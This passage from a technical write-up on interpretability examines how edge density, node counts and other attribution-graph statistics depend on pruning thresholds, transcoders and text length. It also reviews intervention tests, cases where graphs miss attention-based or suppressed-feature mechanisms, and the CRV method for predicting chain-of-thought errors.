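Dividing the number of remaining edges by the original number is a safer way to describe how much pruning removed. In the example, this gives 4/9 = 0.44 after node pruning and 3/9 = 0.33 with the edge threshold. Unlike density, this share can't rise as pruning deletes more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuit size this way, although it uses a different method, which removes connections between whole components of a model. It selects a threshold for each model by comparing the share of edges kept with how closely the circuit reproduces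 the model's output, and a human reviewer makes the final choice. For one of the smaller models, the chosen circuit keeps 32.9% of the edges, a percentage that partly reflects how the reviewer weighed circuit size against accuracy.

### Before pruning, density describes the layout

Since nearly every allowed pair in an unpruned graph has an edge, however weak, counting the edges amounts to counting the allowed pairs.

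Suppose that a graph has only feature nodes, spread evenly over $L$ layers and $T$ tokens. If one picks two features at random, the probability that the first is in an earlier layer than the second is $(L-1)/2L$. The probability that its token is the same or earlier is $(T+1)/2T$. For a large graph, the density is approximately the product:

$$D_{\text{raw}} \approx \frac{L-1}{2L}\cdot\frac{T+1}{2T}$$

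With 17 layers, the formula gives a density of 0.35 for two tokens, 0.26 for ten and 0.24 for a hundred. It doesn't depend on the weights or the meaning of the text, so an arithmetic question and a geography question of the same length produce graphs with almost the same density if their features are spread in the same way.

The existence of an edge is also weak evidence that the model uses a connection. Ameisen and colleagues studied the virtual weights between features, which are the prompt-independent parts of edges. For the connections of 1,000 features that appear in pruned graphs of addition prompts, they checked across about 150 million tokens whether the two connected features were ever active together. Even among extremely large positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. They see this as a sign of interference, a side effect of packing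 millions of features into the same space. These connections don't appear in attribution graphs, because both ends of an edge there are active. But the same packing can produce small, accidental weights between features that are active together, and an edge count includes those.

Merging nodes changes the layout and can change density far more than pruning does. The densities below are for the graphs in *DifFRACT*, before and after its software merges positions. They are approximate because they come from median node and edge counts.

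| Stage | Graphs for image features | Graphs for text features |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| After merging positions | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| After pruning | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Before merging, edge density is low because the number of backward passes is limited and small weights are cut off. Merging raises it about 25-fold for image features, although the total attribution stays the same. A graph without cycles has a maximum density of 0.5, so the merged graphs have roughly two thirds of the possible edges for image features and more than four fifths for text features. Merging also hides some detail, because a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another may end up with an edge weight close to zero.

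### After pruning, density mostly describes the thresholds

If pruning keeps a share $a$ of the nodes and a share $b$ of the edges, the density of a large graph changes by a factor of about $b/a^2$. The typical reductions that Ameisen and colleagues report are tenfold for nodes and 500-fold for edges, so

$$\frac{b}{a^2} = \frac{1/500}{(1/10)^2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Pruning with an edge threshold of 0.98 would lower a raw density of 0.26 to about 0.05, mostly because of the edge threshold. If nearly all allowed pairs of nodes in a graph have an edge, the same is true after some nodes are deleted, so deleting nodes changes the density only if the remaining ones are arranged differently. With an edge threshold of 1, the density of the pruned graph would stay close to that of a raw graph. With the 0.85 that Birardi and Paulo use, it would be lower than with a threshold of 0.98.

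Pruning can also raise density, as it does in the seven-node example. Node pruning there removes a larger share of the possible pairs (from 42 to 12) than of the edges (from 9 to 4), so the density rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The stricter edge threshold then lowers it to 0.25. In *DifFRACT*, pruning halves the density for image features and reduces it by about 40% for text features. Whether density rises or falls, and by how much, depends on how strict the node and edge thresholds are relative to each other.

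At fixed thresholds, density still depends on graph size. Suppose every node keeps five incoming edges on average. The density is then $5/(n-1)$, which is 0.09 for a graph with 55 nodes and 0.02 for one with 236, the node counts for the security-group acronym at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95. The smaller graph would be more than four times as dense, although its nodes have the same average number of inputs. The average number of edges per node avoids this problem and is easier to interpret.

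Edge density is most informative when two graphs have the same transcoders, thresholds and number of nodes. In that case, fewer edges supply most of the influence in the sparser graph, though edge weights would show this more directly.

### Statistics that depend less on the cut-off

A weak edge adds as much to an edge count as a strong one, but very little to a sum of weights. In the seven-node example, four of the nine edges have a weight of 1. Deleting them removes 44% of the edges but only 15% of the total absolute weight. Statistics that weight nodes and edges by strength therefore tend to change less with the threshold than counts do.

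*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* calculates many statistics of both types. One is the length of the shortest path from any input token to any logit. The paper describes this length as particularly important because a long path could mean that the model is ignoring the prompt. The table compares it with the average path length weighted by influence.

| Graph | Density | Edges per node | Shortest path from a token to the logit | Average path from a token to the logit |
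|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.21 | 1.29 | 2 | 2.88 |
| After node pruning | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.89 |
| With edge threshold 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.00 |

The shortest path grows from 2 edges to 3 when pruning deletes the weak edge from F1 to Y. The average path length hardly changes, because little influence flowed along that path. In a real unpruned graph, the shortest path is often a single edge from a token to the output.

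**Degree** is the number of edges at a node, and degree centrality divides it by $n-1$. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree centrality of a directed graph is twice its density, and reporting both adds no information. The maximum is more useful because it can reveal a hub with unusually many connections, but it also counts weak edges the same as strong ones. Betweenness centrality measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node. Graph software usually treats weights as distances, so the weighted version counts a strong edge as a long one unless the user inverts the weights first.

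**Weakly connected components** are the separate pieces of a graph, ignoring edge direction. An unpruned graph is normally in one piece, because almost every node has some edge to the logit. The number of pieces therefore depends on what pruning deleted and on whether the software keeps nodes that have lost all their edges. The study suggests that a graph in many pieces may indicate a failed computation, but the pieces may also result from these choices.

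**Per-layer histograms** show how many features are active in each layer. Before capping and pruning, they don't depend on the graph's thresholds. With TopK transcoders, however, the histograms at that stage are almost flat, because nearly every layer has its full $k$ active features at each token. Only the capped or pruned histograms can differ between prompts, and they depend on the capping and pruning settings. Histograms also depend on the type of transcoder, since a CLT may show an amplified concept only in the layer where it first appears.

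Proportions can be steadier than counts because they change only if pruning removes a larger share of one kind of node than of another. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the percentage of graph nodes that closely match a single neuron stayed consistent as they pruned more nodes.

**The spread of influence** shows how many nodes matter without requiring a threshold. One can calculate an effective number of nodes from the influence scores $x_s$ of the unpruned graph:

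$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_s x_s\right)^2}{\sum_s x_s^2}$$

If ten nodes have equal scores and all others have zero, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 10. For the seven-node example, it is 2.7² / 1.574 = 4.6. In the earlier example of 100 nodes, where ten hold 70% of the influence, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 20, while a cumulative threshold keeps 40 nodes at 0.8 and 70 at 0.9. Very weak nodes have little effect on $N_{\text{eff}}$. If a cap removes weak features that together hold 5% of the influence, $N_{\text{eff}}$ falls by about 10%, regardless of how many features are removed.

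$N_{\text{eff}}$ still depends on the dictionary. If F1 were split into two features with half its influence each, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would rise from 4.6 to 5.5, but the two features' scores would still sum to 0.7, F1's original score. Summing the influence of all of a concept's features is therefore less sensitive to splitting than any node count, provided the labeler finds them all. The features should also not feed into one another, because the sum double-counts influence that passes through two of them.

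Hanna and Ameisen give an example in which such a share of influence differs but the count does not. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article depends on the word after it, in this case "accountant". They looked for planning features, which represent that later word before the model produces it. The number of planning features was roughly the same whether the article was "a" or "an". But when the article was "an", more of the influence passed through them on prompts the models got right than on those they got wrong. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Switching the features off reduced performance only on the "an" prompts, which fits the difference in influence better than it fits the similar counts.

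Counts of one kind of feature can still be informative within a single model. The two mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had far fewer planning features active when they wrongly answered "a" instead of "an" than when they answered correctly. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had many active in both cases, so the count doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

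## Intervention tests and cases where the graph misses the mechanism

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the original language model. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing a feature's activation in the original model and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model and the original respond to the same change. Completeness and replacement scores can't measure this because they come from a single run with no intervention.

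### How an intervention works

The original model contains no transcoder features, so researchers intervene on a feature by changing its contribution to the MLP outputs. To ablate, or switch off, a feature with an activation of 4, they subtract four times its decoder vector from those outputs. They can also reverse the feature by setting its activation to −4, or amplify it by multiplying its activation.

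Cross-layer features complicate intervention tests because they contribute to several layers. Suppose an intervention changes a feature's contributions to layers 2 and 3 while the model runs. The change at layer 2 may already alter the layer 3 MLP's output, in which case the change at layer 3 would count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance and hold them at those values. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual. Attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout, so these tests can't detect effects on attention.

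One test uses the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path computes the last digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92. The graph was a good guide to which path would fail, but not to the exact answer.

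Researchers have a lot of freedom in such case studies. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once and pick the range of layers with the largest effect. They often reverse features because switching them off changes the output too little. In the acronym graph, reversing the single feature for an A in second position had only a minor effect, and they had to multiply the feature by −5 to see a clear effect. They attribute this partly to the small size of the group. How strong an intervention must be therefore depends partly on how many features the dictionary uses for a concept.

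### Influence compared with the effects of ablation

For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and ablated every feature in turn. They measured how far each ablation moved the model's output probabilities from $P$ to $Q$, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is summed over possible next tokens and is zero if the probabilities don't change. The feature's influence score predicted the divergence best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit, then its activation. This supports using influence for pruning, because ranking by direct edge weight or activation would more often delete features that matter.

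The comparison used the logarithms of both quantities, so it mainly tests whether influence gets the order of magnitude right. It does not test direction, because KL divergence is never negative and influence is calculated without signs. A feature that inhibits the answer can therefore pass the test as well as one that promotes it.

A similar test covers effects between features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature from its own layer to two layers later, and recorded how much every later feature changed as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph (1 means the two rankings are identical) averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a high influence in the graph but no effect when ablated, or the reverse. *DifFRACT* reports slightly lower rank correlations for its image generator.

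These results support influence scores for individual nodes but don't validate node counts or edge density, because no ablation tests whether a graph with twice as many edges corresponds to a more connected computation.

### Why a direct edge can hardly fail

Some of this agreement comes from the design of the tests. In the seven-node example, the edge from F1 to F3 has a weight of 6, the dot product of F1's contribution with F3's encoder vector. Switching off F1 in the original model, with attention patterns still fixed, removes that contribution and lowers F3's input by 6, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge.

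Ameisen and colleagues point out that the result is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the target's own layer, and nearly guaranteed otherwise. In a path from feature A through B and C to an output token, inhibiting A will therefore inhibit B. Only the effects on C and the output test the graph, because they depend on how the model's own MLPs respond to the change in B. The correlation of 0.72 includes pairs with direct edges as well as pairs connected through other features, so it probably overstates how well graphs predict effects over several steps.

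Hanna and Ameisen separated direct from indirect effects in their study of planning in Qwen-3 models. When they multiplied the planning features by 5 on prompts where "an" is the correct article, the models chose "an" much more often. They then repeated this with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. The effects were much weaker, and amplification reduced performance as often as it improved it. This fits the graphs, in which the planning features act largely through other features that promote "a" or "an".

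The study also tested randomly selected features that were active at the last token as a baseline. Ablating these sometimes reduced performance too, but amplifying them did not improve it. A drop in performance after ablation is therefore weaker evidence for a graph than an improvement the graph predicted.

### How errors grow over layers

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at a single token in both this model and the original, such as altering a feature in an early layer or adding a random vector to the residual stream. They kept attention frozen in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the unchanged run from the changed one, which gave one difference vector per model.

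One layer after the intervention, the predicted and true changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a similarity of 0.8, even with the best scaling, the prediction would have a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the true change's squared length, close to the measured error.

Over further layers, the direction of the predicted change became gradually less accurate, and its size could be far from the true one. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities.

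Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they have higher replacement scores. A better score on the graph metrics therefore doesn't imply a more faithful model. The case studies succeeded despite these errors, perhaps because they mostly involved predicting whether a few selected groups of features would go up or down, which is much easier than predicting a whole vector.

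*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another check, which compares three ways of replacing MLPs with transcoders and doesn't require changing any features. The first replaces all MLPs but gives each transcoder the input it would have had in the original model. The second also replaces all MLPs, but each transcoder receives the output of the altered layers before it, including their errors. The third replaces one MLP at a time. If the transcoders reproduced each MLP's computation exactly, all three would give similar results. A large gap would show that the transcoders work only on the inputs the original model supplies. The local replacement model always has those inputs until somebody intervenes, so its graph can look accurate even if the gap is large.

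### Matched-random controls

If an intervention on a labelled group of features has the predicted effect, the labels may be right, or any group of that size might have had the same effect. Birardi and Paulo tested this with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, most of them attempts to swap one answer for another. For example, on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, they suppressed the features labelled as Indiana and Indianapolis and amplified the features that a graph about Minnesota had linked to Minnesota and Saint Paul. The model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. By default, they multiplied the suppressed features by −2 and the amplified ones by 20. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the model recompute its attention patterns.

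For each swap, a matched-random control used the same number of features, with the same distribution over layers, drawn from outside all the labelled groups. Another control took features in descending order of influence, regardless of label, until their total influence equalled that of the labelled features. The table gives the share of swaps in which the new answer appeared in the model's text.

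| Domain | Labelled features | Matched random | Matched on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled features did far better in the first three domains. For painters, the influence control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and the difference from the labelled features was not statistically significant.

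Removing the original answer was much easier than installing a new one. At the default settings, the labelled features removed it in 93% of swaps for state capitals, 64% for authors, 64% for founders and 38% for painters. The random features removed it in 83%, 88%, 87% and 74%, respectively, so they did so more often than the labelled features in three of the four domains. These random sets would have passed a test that only checks whether ablating a circuit removes the answer.

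The comparison in the table slightly favours the labelled features. Their result is the best of seven combinations of groups, with a search for the right strength, while the influence control had one set of features per swap and the random control had three. At the default settings, without any selection, the labelled features succeeded in 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4% of swaps, and single random draws in 4.6%, 0%, 0.5% and 0%. The figures for state capitals are inconsistent, because the best of three random draws can't have a lower success rate (0.7%) than the average draw (4.6%) if both use the same criterion. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap in that domain.

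In a smaller experiment directly relevant to feature counts, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer for 49 other states to Austin, using various sets of features taken from the Dallas graph.

| Features amplified | Average number per intervention | States for which the swap worked |
|---|---|---|
| Automated groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 |
| Human-annotated groups | 4 | 38 of 49 |
| Top 100 by influence | 100 | 6 of 49 |
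| Top 200 by influence | 200 | 1 of 49 |

Four well-chosen features did almost as well as 97 and far better than the 200 most influential ones. The number of features in a set and their total influence are therefore poor predictors of the set's effect on the model.

Influence can still select relevant features, since about 90% of the 21 most influential features in the Dallas graph belong to the labelled groups. In an earlier version of the experiment, the software used the labels to try different subsets of the most influential features, and the top 200 succeeded for 82% of the states. The labels seem to add information about which features to change together. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the human-annotated features, those features failed for all 49 states, so trying several subsets was not enough by itself.

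### A circuit known in advance

Researchers can also test attribution graphs on a task whose mechanism is already known from other methods. Goodfire did this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote those after it.

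The cross-layer transcoder has related features, but they match only partially. One of the strongest promotes years above about 60 for almost any starting year, so it promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another contributes only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by attribution, promotes small numbers, which works against the correct answer.

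A count of influential features would include all three equally. The mismatch could mean that the transcoder divides the model's method into many special cases. But Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and selecting them from many prompts might have removed some of the oddities. Goodfire also ran no interventions, so the study doesn't establish whether the original model depends on these features.

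### When attention does the work

The clearest failures of attribution graphs involve attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". Researchers understand this behaviour, called induction, from much smaller models. An attention head finds the token that followed "Aunt" last time and copies it. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, edges run from features for the token "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally", because the method holds the attention pattern fixed.

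The usual statistics would make the prompt look simple and well explained, although the graph omits the step that determines the answer. The paths are short and lead back to a prompt token, so the replacement and completeness scores can be high. A few features cover most of the influence, so the pruned count can be low. Edge density would not reveal the omission either, because it depends on size and thresholds, as in any other graph.

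The graph also misses a less familiar mechanism, the one Haiku uses to answer a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph for the answer "B" consists mainly of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which promotes "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They later found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features direct attention to the correct option, but the model may instead link each letter to its option in some other way and look the letter up directly.

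The three features are active, so the full active-feature count includes them. But influence scores ignore effects on attention patterns, so these features may score low and be pruned. A model that guessed "B" might then produce a pruned graph similar to that of one that knew the date. Interventions that freeze attention would also miss the features' role. The same limitation may explain why the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, since Ameisen and colleagues think it acts mainly through attention.

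Extending attribution to attention is possible because of how heads compute it. Before normalisation over positions, the score that a head gives to position $j$ when it looks back from position $i$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the rescaled residual streams, and the head's matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into a query and a key. Each residual stream is a sum of contributions from features, tokens and errors. If $u_a$ are the contributions at position $i$ and $v_b$ those at position $j$, the score divides into

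$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} u_a^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, v_b$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of contributions. For the Aunt Sally prompt, one would expect a large term pairing a "this token is Aunt" feature at the end of the prompt with a "the previous token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". The number of pairs makes the analysis difficult. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that a behaviour may also be spread over several heads. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, so explaining one score is not enough to explain the weight.

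Four months after the original method appeared, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add this information to attribution graphs. To explain attention with fewer pieces, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the joint query-key space into a few interpretable components. A head attends strongly where query and key features align within one of these components. They checked the method in a simplified setting before applying it to language models.

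*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, and then measures which heads carry each edge of an attribution graph. In the example it shows, five heads account for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original model. Knowing which heads carry an edge does not explain why they attended where they did. The graph describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

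Explaining attention patterns would also add nodes and edges to the graph, so its feature counts and edge densities would not be comparable with those from graphs that treat attention as fixed.

### When the absence of a feature matters

Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. According to Ameisen and colleagues, features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress these "can't answer" features. The model can say which sport Michael Jordan plays partly because they stay off. The graph has no nodes for inactive features, so it omits this part of the mechanism.

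Suppose the seven-node example had another feature, F4, at the same layer and token as F3, with inputs of +5 from E2 and −6 from F1, and that each unit of F4 lowered Y by 1. F4's pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive and missing from the graph. Without F4 in the model, switching off F1 reduces Y from 10 to 1. With F4 in the model, switching off F1 also raises F4's activation from 0 to 5, which brings Y down to −4.

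The graph looks the same whether or not F4 exists. The active-feature count excludes F4 because F4 is inactive. The completeness score stays at 0.94 and the replacement score at 0.85, because a feature with zero activation contributes nothing to any node and leaving it out adds no error. Even a graph with perfect scores could omit any number of suppressed features. Adding F4 by hand would change the node count and the edge density, but the graph contains no sign that F4 is missing.

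Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name, such as Michael Jordan, and one with an unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin". They looked for features that were active on at least one of the two prompts and included the relevant ones in the graph. They expect contrastive pairs to be important in many future analyses. But the method requires a guess about what to contrast, and they regard finding suppressed features without such a guess as an open problem. They mention ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on as one possible approach.

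Once a researcher has chosen an inactive feature, explaining why it is off is straightforward. *DifFRACT* decomposes the feature's pre-activation instead of its activation, which works even when the pre-activation is negative. For F4, this gives +5 from E2 and −6 from F1, so F1 is the cause. This may not be enough with TopK transcoders, because a feature can be off even when its pre-activation is positive.

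### When error nodes cover the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, using a prompt with scrambled letters and irregular capitals. The model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal are active at the start of the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the prompt is so unlike the transcoders' training data.

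This failure shows up much more clearly in some statistics than in others. The replacement score should be low, since most paths lead back to error nodes, but completeness can still look acceptable if paths are long. With a replacement score of 0.2 and an average path of four edges, completeness would be 0.8, the same as for the cross-layer "telephone" graph. Summing the influence of error nodes separately for each token would be more informative than either score, because it would show where in the prompt the explanation stops.

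The feature count is ambiguous for scrambled text. It may be low if few features activate on the text, but with TopK transcoders it hardly varies. The number of error nodes before pruning depends only on the number of layers and tokens, so only the share left after pruning can indicate a problem, and only if the software can prune error nodes.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a graph with many of them would tend to have low edge density. A graph of 100 nodes can have a density of up to 0.5 without error nodes, but no more than about 0.10 if 90 of the nodes are error nodes. Low density could therefore indicate many error nodes, but strict edge pruning also lowers density.

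In the answer-swapping experiments, the prompts about paintings had the highest rate of error nodes (17%) and the lowest success rate. Birardi and Paulo suggest that their interventions could not reach part of the mechanism. They also give other reasons, for example that first names like Claude have many associations besides painting. Four domains are too few to separate these causes.

Better transcoders would leave less to the error nodes, but recent results show that improving on one measure doesn't guarantee improving on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction (how closely the transcoders match each MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole altered model matches the original's predictions). They class the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction. All the versions built from sparse neurons beat transcoders on replacement, though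 some did worse on reconstruction. The corrections applied to the neurons were trained partly to match the original's predictions, which may explain some of the neurons' advantage.

Other recent transcoders match the original model's predictions closely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared replacement models with the originals at four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompts for each stage of its task. At the smallest size, the two models agreed on the most likely token 98.7% of the time. The 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported is not comparable, because they excluded prompts on which the original model was confident. The 2026 paper argues that the 98.7% rules out poor transcoders as the reason it found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest model. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement model can produce the same token by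 a different route, and ordinary prompts don't show how it would respond to an intervention or to scrambled text.

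## Studies that predict model errors from graph statistics

Several studies compute graph statistics for hundreds or thousands of right and wrong answers and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds, the statistics carry some information about errors. Showing that this information comes from a failed computation is harder, because node counts and density also change with text length, and length alone can predict errors.

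### How Circuit-based Reasoning Verification works

The most detailed of these studies is *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), checks each step of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. They hypothesise that the graphs of wrong steps differ recognisably from those of correct steps, and that a sparse, fragmented graph may indicate that the flow of information has broken down.

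The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, solves three kinds of problem. Two are artificial: Boolean expressions made of True, False, "and", "or" and "not", and arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. Both come in four levels of difficulty, with 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. The third is GSM8K, a public set of mathematical word problems. For each step, the software builds a graph at the step's last token, using per-layer TopK transcoders with $k = 128$. It keeps at most 4,096 feature nodes, prunes the graph to about 80% of the influence, and computes three families of statistics:

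- **Global statistics** include the total number of active features, the numbers of feature and error nodes left after pruning, and the probability and entropy of the model's output.
- **Node statistics** describe the influence and activation of the nodes, and include a histogram of features by layer.
- **Topological statistics** include the number of edges, their weights, density, centrality, path lengths and the number of separate pieces.

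A gradient-boosting classifier uses these numbers to score how likely the step is to be wrong. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

For the artificial problems, two checks must agree on whether a step is correct. In the first, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judges the step. In the second, the researchers prompt the 8B model to restate the expression in its current, simplified form, and a program tests whether its value is still right. Only the judge checks GSM8K steps. The judge agreed with human annotators on 84.1% of about 700 sampled Boolean and arithmetic steps. The researchers discard everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it is unclear whether correct arithmetic on a wrong number counts as correct.

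These rules leave out most errors. If the data cover all 40,000 arithmetic expressions, the accuracy reported for Llama implies about 9,250 wrong final answers, but only about 1,900 wrong steps remain. For Boolean expressions, about 250 wrong steps remain, compared with about 3,900 wrong answers at the three harder levels alone. The CRV paper acknowledges that ambiguous errors are more likely to be left out, so its results apply mainly to errors that are easy to recognise.

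### How well CRV finds wrong steps

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong step higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50%. When errors are rare, AUROC can be high even if most flagged steps are correct. The study therefore also reports AUPR, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are wrong as the classifier flags more steps. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of wrong steps in the data.

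| Problems | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | AUPR, CRV | AUPR, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 5.59 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 10.80 |

The baselines use either the model's output logits or its hidden states, the internal activation vectors. CRV beats all of them, but by very different margins. Its AUPR is about 24 times the share of wrong steps for arithmetic, but only about twice that share for GSM8K. Even for arithmetic, catching 95% of the errors requires flagging 37% of the correct steps. In a test set of about 31,000 steps with some 370 errors, that means about 32 false alarms for every error found. The CRV paper presents the method as a scientific instrument, not a practical verifier, because building a graph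 for every step takes so much computation.

The Boolean result, an AUROC of 75.87, is imprecise because the researchers test on a fifth of the data, which contains only about 50 wrong steps. By a standard approximation, the figure could be off by about eight points in either direction.

The baselines may also be easy to beat. Most of them aren't trained on labelled errors, whereas CRV's classifier is trained on about 1,500 wrong arithmetic steps. The two trained baselines are probes, small classifiers that take the average hidden state over a step as input. They score about 54 for arithmetic, barely above chance. The study doesn't include a classifier trained on the step's length and position, which would be a more informative comparison for interpreting graph statistics.

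### Which statistics carry the signal

To find out which statistics matter, the researchers removed one family at a time and retrained the classifier on the arithmetic steps.

| Statistics used | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 28.92 |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 24.35 |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 23.25 |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 26.83 |

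In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, removing the topological statistics (density, edge counts, centrality and path lengths) lowers AUROC by only 1.6 points, the smallest drop from removing any family of statistics. The statistics relevant to the hypothesis about sparse, fragmented graphs therefore contribute little to the paper's strongest result.

The contribution of feature counts is harder to isolate. Removing the global statistics also removes the output's probability and entropy, which can be computed without a graph. The classifier can also still recover the pruned feature count by summing the layer histogram, which belongs to the node family. Training on each family alone would show how much it can predict, but the study reports only results with one family removed.

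Predicting errors doesn't seem to require complicated combinations of graph statistics. Logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of them, scores 89.5 on arithmetic and 73.8 on GSM8K, where it scores higher than gradient boosting.

The study plots five statistics for correct and wrong GSM8K steps, including density and the total number of active features. It reports that all five differ significantly, with medium to large effect sizes. The text does not give the direction of the differences, so readers have to judge from the plots whether wrong steps have sparser graphs, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers project all the statistics onto two dimensions, the wrong steps form a dense group within the wider range of correct ones. There is a region with only correct steps, but none with only wrong steps.

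### How length enters the count and the density

With these transcoders, the total number of active features grows by about 4,096 per token before the cap and is nearly constant after it. The CRV paper reports that the total differs clearly between correct and wrong steps, so it was most likely counted before the cap and mostly measures length.

For instance, if wrong steps came after 150 tokens of text on average and correct steps after 120, the totals would average about 614,000 and 492,000. The difference would be large and statistically significant, and a classifier could use it, but it would contain no information about the model's computation beyond the token count.

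Text length can also affect density, because longer texts have more error nodes, which have no incoming edges. If a graph has 4,096 feature nodes and one error node per layer and token, going from 100 to 200 tokens raises the number of error nodes from 3,200 to 6,400 and lowers density before pruning by about 30%. If wrong steps tend to come later in a solution, their graphs could be sparser for this reason alone. CRV measures density after pruning, and pruning could weaken or remove the effect, depending on how many error nodes survive.

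Length and errors are related in these data. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic falls from 94.83% with three operators to 52.8% with ten, and expressions with ten operators take more tokens to write. Under the judge's instructions for GSM8K, introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" count as correct, and these usually come early, when the text is still short. Discarding everything after the first error has the opposite effect, because it removes late steps from failed solutions. The net effect is unclear, and the paper reports no control for length, such as matching correct and wrong steps by number of tokens or dividing the total count by that number.

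### Difficulty and the position of a step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* checks for the effect of difficulty by reporting arithmetic results separately for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators. CRV outperformed the baselines at each of these levels. The paper omits the easiest level because it had too few errors.

A rough calculation also suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the result. If each of the four levels had the same number of correct steps, and wrong steps were distributed in proportion to wrong final answers, ranking steps by the number of operators would give an AUROC of about 69, far below 92.47. The AUROC would be even lower if harder problems had more correct steps, which they probably do because their solutions are longer.

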